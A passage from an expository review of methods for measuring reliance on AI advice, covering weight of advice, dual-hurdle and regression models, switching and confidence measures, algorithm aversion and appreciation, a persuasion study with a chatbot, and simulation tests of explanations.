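The evidence for this depends on the order of the questions. In one experiment, 119 people estimated the carbon footprints of products. For each product, they learned that they were either very likely (80%) or very unlikely (20%) to receive advice. Their WOA was 4.6 percentage points lower when they received advice that had been unlikely than when it had been likely. Another 297 people estimated the number of objects in photographs with the same odds, and the difference was 2.3 points. *Advanced Statistical Modeling of Ecological Constraints in Information Sampling and Utilization*, a dissertation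 on how people gather and use advice, confirms this trial-by-trial effect with a different statistical method.

The effect disappeared in experiments where people gave all their initial estimates before seeing any advice. The largest of these had 1,111 participants, and the difference between those who expected advice and those who didn't was only 0.2 points. Nobody knows why the order matters, but perhaps people treat a question as finished once they have moved on to the next, whether or not they expect to return to it.

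The apartment experiment used this second order, so surprise at encountering a model probably didn't lower its participants' WOA much. Even in the other kind of experiment, an effect of two to five points is small compared with the effect of the advice gap.

### What an average hides

An average WOA of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the participants ignored it and the other half copied it. If participants and advisors are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, moving halfway cuts the typical error by about 30%. Ignoring or copying the advice leaves the typical error unchanged, because each participant ends up with one of the two original estimates.

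Averages also make it hard to see what a change to an AI system has done. Suppose 40% of people ignore a model's predictions and 60% move halfway toward them, for an average WOA of 0.30. Showing people one explanation of the model's output might lead half of those who ignored it to move halfway too. Another explanation might have no effect on them but lead the rest to move two thirds of the way. Both would raise the average to 0.40, but only the first would help a designer who wanted to reach people who ignore the model.

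Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, propose a model that separates these effects. Their dual-hurdle model assumes that people first decide whether to decline the advice (a WOA of 0), adopt it (a WOA of 1) or compromise. Only those who compromise go on to decide how far to move. The probabilities at the first stage are

P(decline) = exp(a) / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

P(adopt) = exp(b) / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

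P(compromise) = 1 / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are scores that add up the effects of the factors being studied, such as the advice gap or the label on the advisor. If both scores are 0, each response has a probability of one third. If a larger gap lowered a to −1 and left b at 0, the probability of declining would fall to 16% and the probabilities of the other two responses would rise to 42% each.

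At the second stage, the model describes the WOAs of people who compromise with a beta distribution, a flexible curve that covers only values between 0 and 1. One further score sets the average of that curve, μ, and another sets how closely the answers cluster around it. The overall average is then

average WOA = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × μ

so a researcher can see which part of it has changed.

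Himmelstein and Budescu used the model to reanalyse the experiment on European capitals. WOA was low for near advice because people declined it in the first stage. The general tendency to favour one's own opinion came from the second stage, where people who compromised stayed closer to their own estimates.

They also reanalysed data from Logg, Minson and Moore, who had reported that people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person ("algorithm appreciation"). The effect came from the first stage, where laypeople and experts were both more likely to adopt an estimate outright if it came from an algorithm. This affects how we interpret the finding, because copying an algorithm's answer differs from giving it somewhat more weight.

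Helmer and colleagues applied the same approach in their 2026 meta-analysis. Compromise was the most common response overall, but the mix of responses varied widely between studies and between participants. In some studies, people declined advice more often than they compromised. Two experiments with the same average WOA may therefore have very different mixes of responses, and a researcher can't assume that a new experiment will have the usual mix.

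The dual-hurdle model uses a beta distribution, which stops at 0 and 1, so researchers still have to drop or truncate answers outside that range. The model also treats a WOA of exactly 0 as a decision to decline the advice. Someone who rounds her prices to the nearest $50,000 might give the advice a small weight, round back to her original price and appear to have ignored it. The pattern of answers alone also can't establish how hard anyone was thinking, although Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as low-effort and the second as high-effort.

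### Estimating the weight by regression

Researchers can also estimate the weight statistically from the equation for noisy answers at the start of this section, instead of dividing by the gap. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) argue in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* that this describes advice taking better. The initial estimate and the advice are inputs and the final estimate is the person's output, but WOA combines all three in one ratio.

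In its basic form, their model for person i answering question j is

Fᵢⱼ = ωᵢⱼAᵢⱼ + (1 − ωᵢⱼ)Iᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where F is the final estimate, A the advice, I the initial estimate and ε the noise. The weight ω has an equation of its own:

ωᵢⱼ = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ + β₁xᵢⱼ

β₀ is the average weight. The term uᵢ is how far this person's weight tends to differ from the average, and vⱼ is how far weights on this question tend to differ from it. The last term covers anything the researcher wants to test, so x might be 1 if the advice came from an AI and 0 if it came from a person. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects regression because it combines effects that apply to everyone (the βs) with differences between individual people and questions.

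The model doesn't divide by the gap, so an answer with a gap of $4,000 and $20,000 of noise is $20,000 off the line, like any other answer with that much noise. Answers with no gap can stay in the data, but they carry no information about the weight, because the predicted final estimate is the same whatever the weight is.

The method can also show how much weights vary between people and between hypotheses. In *Time for an Update*, Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024) asked 297 people how likely various psychological hypotheses were to be true, showed them the results of 4 to 12 invented studies on each, and asked again. The advice in the model was the share of studies that supported the hypothesis. Weights varied much more between people (a standard deviation of 0.24) than between hypotheses (0.05), which an average WOA would not have shown.

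Regression can also handle several advisors, which a single ratio can't, because each advisor has a different gap between its forecast and the participant's initial one. In some rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri showed participants forecasts from both AIs. Using a simpler regression with the same weights for everyone, they estimated a weight of 0.37 on enterprise AI, 0.28 on personal AI and 0.35 on the participant's own initial forecast. Estimating separate weights for the two AIs works only if their gaps vary separately. If both AIs always gave similar forecasts, no method could separate their effects.

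The basic equation assumes that the weight doesn't depend on the gap, which the experiments by Schultze and colleagues contradict. Researchers can add the gap as a predictor, but the result can depend on the shape they assume for its effect. Schreiner and colleagues first added it as a straight line and found no effect. When they also added a logarithmic term, they found that people gave the most weight to evidence at a moderate distance from their own beliefs.

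The method also doesn't reveal how each participant uses advice. If half the participants always declined the advice and half always adopted it, the regression would give an average weight of 0.5 and a large spread between people, but it wouldn't show that nobody was in the middle. If each participant declined half the time and adopted half the time, the average would still be 0.5, but the spread between people would disappear because the switching would be counted as noise.

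Rebholz and colleagues also reanalysed data on algorithm appreciation and again found the effect. In the regression, laypeople gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from people, while experts weighted both about the same. Himmelstein and Budescu had found that experts were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice. Both results could be right, for instance if experts also declined the algorithm's advice more often. But someone who read only one of the analyses would get a different idea of what experts do than someone who read only the other.

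### Averaging ratios or pooling the data

Estimating a separate weight for each person requires many answers from each. When researchers have fewer, they often pool everyone's answers and fit a single weight. That weight can be very different from the average weight of advice, even with the same data.

Suppose there are only two answers. In the first, the advice is 10 away from the person's initial estimate, and the person doesn't move. In the second, the advice is 100 away, and the person moves 80 toward it. The weights of advice are 0 and 0.80, so the average is 0.40.

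The pooled approach looks for the one weight, w, that best predicts both shifts. It minimises the sum of the squared errors:

(0 − 10w)² + (80 − 100w)²

Setting the slope to zero gives the general formula

w = Σ(gap × shift) / Σ(gap²)

which here is (10 × 0 + 100 × 80) / (10² + 100²) = 8,000 / 10,100 = 0.79.

Both figures are correctly calculated averages of the two WOAs, but the pooled weight counts each WOA in proportion to its squared gap. The second gap is ten times the first, so the second answer counts a hundred times as much. If people gave the same weight to advice at every gap, the two methods would agree apart from noise, and the pooled weight would usually be more precise, because noise distorts WOA less when the gap is large. If people give more weight to advice that is further away, as they do over part of the range that Schultze and colleagues tested, the pooled weight will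 be higher.

Liu and Sinchaisri report both figures for the rounds in which participants saw one source of advice. Each source had two such rounds, so each row of the table is based on up to 138 answers.

| Source of advice | Average WOA | Pooled weight | 95% interval for the pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
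| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 |

Enterprise AI ranks first by pooled weight but last by average WOA, and the two measures also imply different levels of trust in it. If we read the weights as judgements about precision, the pooled weight of 0.65 implies that participants thought enterprise AI was almost twice as precise as they were, while the average WOA of 0.38 implies that they thought it was only about 60% as precise.

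The evidence for either ranking is weak, however. The intervals for the pooled weights overlap heavily, and none of the differences in average WOA is statistically significant (p = 0.38 for the two AIs, 0.18 for enterprise AI against the human expert, and 0.48 for personal AI against the human expert). Liu and Sinchaisri add that the lack of significance doesn't show that the sources are equivalent. Participants also saw each source on different forecasting problems, always in the same order, so even a clear difference might have come from the problems or from practice rather than from the source.

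The difference between the two columns is more informative. Enterprise AI's pooled weight can be so far above its average WOA only if participants tended to move a larger share of the way to the advice when it was further from their first estimate. A few answers may account for much of this. When Liu and Sinchaisri added five participants they had excluded from the main analysis, the pooled weight for enterprise AI rose from 0.65 to 0.70. A single typing error could also raise the pooled weight. Someone who enters 90 instead of 900, sees advice of 850 and corrects herself will have a first estimate very far from the advice and a WOA above 1, though she may not have taken the advice.

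Pooled weights may also predict individual answers poorly. Liu and Sinchaisri used the weights they had estimated from rounds with both AIs to predict participants' final forecasts in later rounds. The predictions were off by 30 units on average, while the forecasts themselves were only 25 units from the true answers.

Researchers should prefer average WOA, with a sensible rule for small gaps, if they want to know how people usually treat advice. They may prefer the pooled weight for studying large disagreements, as long as they check that it isn't largely determined by a handful of answers. Reporting both takes little extra work, and a large difference between them suggests that the weight depends on the gap.

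Both figures cover only people who have seen the advice. In ten rounds of the same experiment, participants could see personal AI's forecast only by typing a code in time. They saw it in 51% of rounds when they had ten seconds to type four characters, and in 20% when they had eight seconds to type ten. In that hardest version, 31 of 58 attempts to type the code failed. Leaving out the rounds without advice would make personal AI look more influential than it was, but counting them as a WOA of zero would treat people who typed too slowly as if they had rejected the advice.

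## What replaces weight of advice when the answer is a choice or a conversation?

Researchers can calculate weight of advice only when the person's answer and the AI's advice are both single numbers. In many decisions, neither is a number. For example, a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy may consult a chatbot that replies with several paragraphs of considerations and no number.

On a yes-or-no question, we can still calculate WOA by counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, but it tells us little. If the person and the AI give the same initial answer, WOA is undefined. If they differ, WOA is 0 when she keeps her answer and 1 when she changes it. Questions with several options are harder, because the options often have no order. If a doctor changes her diagnosis from asthma to bronchitis after the AI suggests pneumonia, we can't say whether she has moved halfway toward the AI's answer.

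### Agreement and switching

When the answer is a choice, researchers count how often people's answers match the AI's. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, used two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. Among cases where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's, the switch fraction is the share in which she changed to the AI's answer. If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the switch fraction equals average WOA.

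Here are ten decisions by one person:

| Case | Initial answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Final answer matches the AI's | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| 2 | No | No | No | Yes | – |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | No | Yes | – |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| 8 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
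| 9 | No | No | No | Yes | – |
| 10 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Seven of her ten final answers match the AI's, so her agreement fraction is 0.7. She had already given six of those seven answers before she saw the AI's, so her agreement fraction would have been 0.6 even if she had ignored the AI completely. She initially disagreed with the AI on four questions and switched to its answer on one, so her switch fraction is 0.25.

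If nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, then

agreement fraction = a + (1 − a) × switch fraction

where a is the share of cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. Someone who agrees with the AI at first in only two cases out of ten, and switches in half of the other eight, has an agreement fraction of 0.6. That is lower than the woman's 0.7, although he is twice as willing to switch.

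Accuracy alone can produce a lot of initial agreement. If a person and an AI are each right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will give the same answer to a yes-or-no question 62.5% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, they will agree 82% of the time. An agreement fraction of 0.82 could therefore come from someone who never looked at the AI's answers. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) calls switching to the AI's answer the stricter measure because a person has to switch on purpose.

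The agreement fraction and the switch fraction can rank groups in opposite orders. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) compared an "overtrust" condition with an "undertrust" condition. The agreement fraction was higher with overtrust, but the switch fraction was higher with undertrust. This could happen if people who trusted the system started with the same answer as the system and disagreed only when they felt sure.

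Switching also seems to be a more sensitive measure than agreement. In the main experiment by Yin and colleagues, 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Everyone saw the same predictions from a model, but the researchers told different groups that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and told one group nothing about its accuracy. Before participants received any feedback, the groups' average agreement fractions were between 0.73 and 0.89, and their average switch fractions were between 0.2 and 0.6. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching and 3.6% of the variation in agreement.

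Half of these participants earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer, on top of a flat $1.50. The bonus had no detectable effect on either measure, which gives a little more reason to trust flat-fee experiments such as the one with apartments.

The switch fraction ignores every case where the person initially agreed with the AI, so it needs more data. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $100,000. Each participant judged only 16 profiles in the main part of the experiment, which left too few disagreements for the statistical tests to detect differences in switching.

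Disagreements are also not a random sample of cases. An AI that contradicts people mostly when they are sure of their answers will have a lower switch fraction than one that contradicts them mostly when they are guessing, even if people trust both equally.

Switching also doesn't measure trust itself. After each profile, participants in *Why not both?* rated how much they had relied on the model and how much they trusted its prediction. Their reported reliance was 33% higher when they switched, but their reported trust was only 6% higher. When they and the model had agreed from the start, they rated their reliance below 3 out of 7 in 29% of cases, so participants often gave the same answer as the model without relying on it much.

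### Confidence shifts

An AI can influence a person without changing her answer, for example by moving her from almost certain of "no" to barely preferring it. Researchers can detect this by asking participants how likely each answer is. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) also used speed dating, but participants gave the likelihood of a second date on a slider from 0% to 100%. If the AI gives a percentage too, researchers can calculate WOA as usual.

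The same person can appear to follow advice much more in one format than in the other. Suppose an AI puts the chance of a second date at 80%. One person moves from 5% to 45%. His WOA is 0.53, but he would have answered "no" both times. Another moves from 48% to 52%. Her WOA is only 0.125, but her answer would have switched from "no" to "yes".

If the AI says only "yes", there is no percentage to move towards, but researchers can still measure the shift in confidence:

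confidence shift = final confidence in the AI's answer − initial confidence in the AI's answer

If someone is 70% sure of "no" and becomes only 55% sure after the AI says "yes", her confidence in "yes" has risen from 30% to 45%, a confidence shift of 15 points. This measure also works when the person and the AI agree from the start. Someone who goes from 70% to 85% sure of "yes" after the AI agrees has also shifted by 15 points, which neither WOA nor the switch fraction would record.

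The drawback is that equal shifts in confidence may not reflect equal influence. Moving from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:2, a factor of 1.5. Moving from 90% to 95% raises them from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1, though it is half as many points. Someone who starts at 95% can also rise by only 5 points, however much she trusts the AI. Researchers should therefore be careful comparing groups that started with different levels of confidence.

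### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers can also ask people to choose a forecaster instead of an answer, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) did in the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and forecast how well real students had done compared with their classmates. Some began with 15 practice students and saw the true results alongside their own forecasts, a statistical model's forecasts or both. Others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's, but not a mix, would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

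The model was more accurate than people in every study. In the first, people would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison.

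*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used WOA and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from participants in an earlier study. Average WOA was 0.45 for advice labelled as coming from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice labelled as coming from earlier participants. WOA was also higher for the algorithm when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26).

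In the photograph experiment, people's confidence in their own estimates also rose more after advice from the algorithm (8.6 percentage points) than after advice from people (4.5 points).

The difference in measures is an obvious possible explanation, but the experiments also differed in whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes and in what they compared it with. Logg and colleagues helped separate these factors by reusing one of Dietvorst and colleagues' tasks, in which people estimated how US states rank by number of departing airline passengers. Their 403 participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus, without seeing any past results.

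| Experiment | Had people seen the algorithm's results? | Alternative to the algorithm | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, photograph | No | Advice from other people | WOA | 0.45 for the algorithm, 0.30 for people |
| Logg and colleagues, airline passengers | No | Another participant's estimate | Choice | 88% chose the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, airline passengers | No | Their own estimate | Choice | 66% chose the algorithm |
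| Dietvorst and colleagues, airline passengers | No | Their own estimate | Choice | 63% chose the algorithm |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, airline passengers | Yes | Their own estimate | Choice | 55% chose the algorithm |

(The last two rows cover only participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, so they understate how often people in general chose themselves.)

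Most people still preferred the algorithm when they had to choose, so the measure alone doesn't explain the conflict. The alternative mattered more, as 88% chose the algorithm over another person's estimate and 66% chose it over their own. People also chose the algorithm less often after seeing its results, and Dietvorst and colleagues found this even when the alternative was another participant. The two papers are therefore compatible, because people tend to prefer an algorithm to a stranger until they see it make mistakes, and their preference is weaker when the alternative is their own judgment.

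The measure could still matter in other cases, because people with slightly different opinions can make opposite choices. If people bet on whichever forecaster they think is more accurate, someone who would give the algorithm a weight of 0.45 bets on herself, while someone who would give it 0.55 bets on the algorithm. An average WOA of 0.45 for the algorithm counts as appreciation when the average for human advice is 0.30, but most people could still bet on themselves.

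A choice also depends on self-confidence, as WOA does. In another of the five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues made the bonus easier for some participants to earn by accepting any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. These participants were less likely to choose the model. They were about as confident in it as the others were, but they had become more confident in themselves.

The names "aversion" and "appreciation" also exaggerate the disagreement, because Dietvorst and colleagues compare people's choices with the choice that would have earned them most, while Logg and colleagues compare the weight people give an algorithm with the weight they give other people. By Dietvorst's stricter standard, participants in the photograph experiment also used the algorithm too little, since its advice was almost perfect and they moved less than halfway towards it.

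Neither paper reports WOA after people have seen an algorithm make mistakes, so we don't know whether it would fall as choices did. Yin and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that it would. Halfway through, participants saw a summary of their own accuracy and the model's. An exploratory analysis suggests that they trusted the model more if it had been more accurate than they were, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. This may be because they saw a total instead of each mistake, or because they could still decide case by case whether to follow the model.

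Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. An experiment that forces people to accept all of an algorithm's forecasts or none may therefore overstate how averse they would be to it in a job that let them make corrections.

### Advice in a conversation

It can be hard to identify a language model's advice. Suppose someone plans to spend $10,000 on a new roof and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot says most people pay between $4,000 and $7,000, and after two more questions it mentions $5,000. She settles on $8,000. Her WOA is 0.4 if the advice was $5,000 and 0.67 if it was $7,000. If the chatbot had only argued that roofers overcharge, there would be no advised figure from which to calculate WOA, and researchers could report only that she cut her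 budget by $2,000.

In a conversation, people also influence the advice they get. Everyone in the apartment experiment saw the same predictions, but two people who ask a chatbot different questions may hear different arguments. If one then changes her mind and the other doesn't, the difference may come from what they heard rather than how much they trust the chatbot. Many conversations don't lead to one recommended amount, such as a sum to donate, but WOA remains usable when they do.

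*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) shows how to measure a change in opinion without a recommended value. In the study, 407 people in the UK answered questions about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

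The researchers gave the assistant a fixed set of arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. They told it not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts, and gave participants a list of questions to ask it, which made the conversations more alike. With some participants, the assistant was warm, using praise and emojis. With others, it related its points to their work, studies or hobbies. The rest got both or neither.

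Because the assistant argued that the budget was too high, Yazan and colleagues counted a change from approval to rejection as following its advice.

| | Rejected the budget afterwards | Approved it afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved it at first | 166 | 125 | 291 |
| Rejected it at first | 105 | 11 | 116 |

Of the 291 people who approved the budget at first, 57% switched to rejecting it. The equivalent of an agreement fraction would be 67%, because 271 of all 407 people rejected the budget in the end. But 105 of those 271 had already rejected it before they used the assistant. Only 11 people switched from rejecting the budget to approving it.

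Yazan and colleagues measured the confidence shift by subtracting each person's final confidence in the experts from their initial confidence. Average confidence fell from 67 to 60, a shift of 7.0 points. The plain assistant, which used neither warmth nor personal references, produced the largest shift (11.5 points). Warmth alone reduced the shift to 4.0 points, and personal references alone reduced it to 4.4. With both, the shift was 8.2 points, which was not significantly different from the plain assistant's.

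These differences were not detectable in people's decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of initial approvers switched. One explanation is that confidence is the finer measure, and a shift of a few points rarely changes anyone's choice between approval and rejection.

However, the two questions were also about different things, because people rated their confidence in the experts rather than in their own decision. After the conversation, two thirds of participants rejected the experts' budget, yet average confidence in the experts was 60 out of 100. Someone could think the experts had done a competent job and still prefer to spend the money on schools. A shift in confidence is a finer measure of switching only if both concern the same answer.

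Yazan and colleagues describe the switches as deference to the AI over the experts. The experiment doesn't establish this, because participants also heard new arguments, which may have persuaded them regardless of the source. The assistant also spoke after the experts, who couldn't reply, and it was instructed to end its answers by encouraging people to re-evaluate the budget. We can't tell whether people would have favoured the experts if the experts had spoken second.

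Researchers could adapt the method that Logg and colleagues used for numbers. They would give three groups the same arguments, attributed to an AI for one group, to a human analyst for another, and to no one for the third. If 50% switched after reading the unattributed version and 57% after the AI version, only the 7-point difference would be due to the stated source. A fourth group could answer twice without reading any arguments, to measure how many people change their minds anyway.

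Participants who rated the assistant as more honest and unbiased were somewhat more likely to switch. This is only weak evidence of deference, because they gave the ratings after deciding, and some may have rated the assistant highly because they had just agreed with it. It is also hard to separate completely being persuaded by the assistant's arguments from deferring to it. The city was fictional, so participants couldn't check whether the experts had exaggerated the risks, and anyone who found the assistant's arguments convincing had to take some of what it said on trust.

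## What does it show if a person can predict the AI's output?

Weight of advice, switching and confidence shifts measure how an AI's output changes a person's answer. In a simulation task, people instead predict the AI's output, regardless of whether that output is correct.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described two such tasks in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a paper on how to test whether people can understand a model. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output.

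Suppose a model uses six chemical measurements to rate wines as high or low quality. In forward simulation, a person looks at a wine's measurements and predicts the model's rating. In counterfactual simulation, she learns that the model rated the wine low and looks for a change to the measurements that would make it rate the wine high. If f(x) is the model's output for the input x, her forward prediction is correct when it equals f(x), and her counterfactual answer, an altered input x′, is correct when f(x′) differs from f(x).

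Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave both tasks to 340 people, using a wine model like this one and another that sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous. People did worse on the counterfactual task, which requires reasoning backwards from the output to the input. Showing the weight of each measurement helped most for wine, while if-then rules helped most for mushrooms.

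Many researchers now use a simpler version of the counterfactual task, in which they change the input themselves and ask people to predict the new output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, introduced this version because it is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also defines counterfactual simulation this way.

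### How a simulation test works

Hase and Bansal's forward test has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 examples. For each one they see the input, the true answer and the model's prediction, but no explanation.
2. Without looking back at the examples, they predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations of the model's predictions.
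4. They predict the model's outputs for the new inputs again.

The estimated effect of the explanations is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2.

Participants never see an explanation of the case they are predicting, because many explanations give the output away. For example, LIME, a popular method, lists the features that mattered most for one prediction, and the version in this experiment also showed the model's predicted output. Keeping explanations out of the test phase prevents this, but the test then partly measures memory. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

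In the counterfactual test, participants see an input, its true answer, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predict the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The test has no separate learning phase.

Hase and Bansal ran these tests with 32 students, five kinds of explanation and two tasks, which were to judge whether movie reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of the AI's outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised their accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20). A method that compared each case with a similar known case raised their accuracy on the counterfactual test by 10 points (1 to 18).

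No other improvement was statistically significant. With twenty overlapping comparisons, we would expect about one significant result by chance, so these two gains are modest evidence. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants in the forward test also got a second look at the examples. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much the second look helped.

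### Scoring predictions

When the AI's output is a number, the usual score is simulation error:

simulation error = |AI's prediction − person's guess at that prediction|

If a model prices an apartment at $1,200,000 and a person guesses that it will say $1,100,000, her simulation error is $100,000, whatever the apartment sold for. Deviation uses her own final estimate in place of this guess. (The apartment experiments recorded both.)

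When the output is a category, researchers count matches:

simulation accuracy = number of correct guesses / number of cases

Some researchers count only the cases where an explanation implies an answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls the resulting score simulation precision. It can be hard to decide which cases qualify. One explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human on average, because humans live for about 80 years. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it suggested that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed, because the explanation gave no lifespan for either animal.

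Leaving out cases can also make a narrow explanation look better than it is. Suppose an explanation lets people predict 5 of 100 yes-or-no outputs with certainty and doesn't help with the other 95. Its precision is 100%, but people who have to guess the rest will get only about 52 or 53 of the 100 right. For this reason, Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every case.

### The baseline problem

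People can often predict an AI's output without knowing anything about the AI. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the right answers and gives them as predictions will predict 90% of its outputs.

The table compares three people who all know the right answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. The model gets 90 of them right. The last column shows what each person would score on a balanced test, in which the model is right in half the cases.

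| | Correct predictions when the model is right (of 90) | Correct predictions when the model is wrong (of 10) | Simulation accuracy | Accuracy on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right answer | 90 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Also foresees half of the model's errors | 90 | 5 | 95% | 75% |
| Predicts the model perfectly | 90 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

These people differ only on the ten cases where the model errs. A test with 20 ordinary cases would contain about two model errors, so a single case would separate the first person from the second.

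Knowledge of the subject can also look like knowledge of the model. Someone who answers 80% of the questions correctly, with errors unrelated to the model's, will match the model 74% of the time by giving her own answers (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The first person in the table scores 16 points more than she does, though neither knows anything about the model. Numerical predictions have the same problem. If a person and a model both price an apartment within $50,000 of its sale price, she can predict the model's price to within $100,000 by giving her own estimate.

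Hase and Bansal balanced their forward tests so that always predicting that the model would answer correctly would score only 50%. In counterfactual tests, a person can instead assume that the output stays the same. If 80% of the alterations leave it unchanged, that assumption scores 80%. Hase and Bansal therefore chose alterations that changed the output half the time.

A balanced test, where the model is wrong as often as it is right, doesn't show how often someone would predict the model correctly in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. It is more informative to report the person's accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. Both figures are needed because someone who always expects the model to be wrong will foresee all of its errors but mispredict everything else.

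### Is prediction evidence of trust?

The argument for treating simulation as evidence about trust starts from a claim by Jacovi and colleagues that people trust an AI in order to anticipate its behaviour when something is at risk. If so, people who can predict an AI's outputs have at least part of what trust is supposed to provide. They can also use this ability to calibrate their trust case by case.

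Jacovi and colleagues deny that a simulation task verifies trust. They accept it as a sign of whether trust has achieved its goal, but that use assumes the person already trusts the AI.

Suppose a bank's model rejects every applicant under 30 and approves everyone else. A loan officer works out the rule and predicts every output correctly, so her simulation accuracy is 100%, but she never switches to the model's answer because the rule is bad. Jacovi and colleagues would call this warranted distrust, because the model's own failings caused it. Another officer who thought the rule was sensible could have the same simulation accuracy and follow the model every time, so simulation accuracy alone can't show whether a person trusts the model.

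People can also trust an AI whose outputs they can't predict. A chess player may consult a program because she doesn't know what move it will suggest but expects the move to be strong. Jacovi and colleagues use "anticipation" to mean the belief that an AI will work as intended, which is closer to the player's expectation than to the ability to predict specific outputs, which simulation tasks measure.

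Simulation tasks also test one output at a time. Jacovi and colleagues point out that such tests can't show whether an AI protects people's privacy or how its outputs are distributed over a large sample. A loan officer might predict most of an AI's individual decisions correctly without noticing that it rejects one group of applicants more often than another.

These objections about measurement seem right to me. Simulation accuracy is evidence of how well someone knows what an AI will do. Researchers need a separate measure to learn whether that knowledge makes her trust or distrust the AI.

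### Does simulation predict how people decide?

Even if simulation doesn't measure trust, it might be an easy way to find out which explanations help people make good decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time.

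The AI explained its judgements for half of the meals by showing four photographs of plates it considered similar, and for the other half by listing the main ingredients it recognized. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
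|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Making the decision: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making the decision: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Making the decision: trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The study found no difference in how accurately people predicted the AI's output when its explanations showed similar plates of food or listed ingredients. But when people made their own decisions, seeing similar plates helped them catch more of the AI's errors. People who predicted the AI's output said they trusted it more when it showed similar plates, while those who made decisions said they trusted it more when it listed ingredients.

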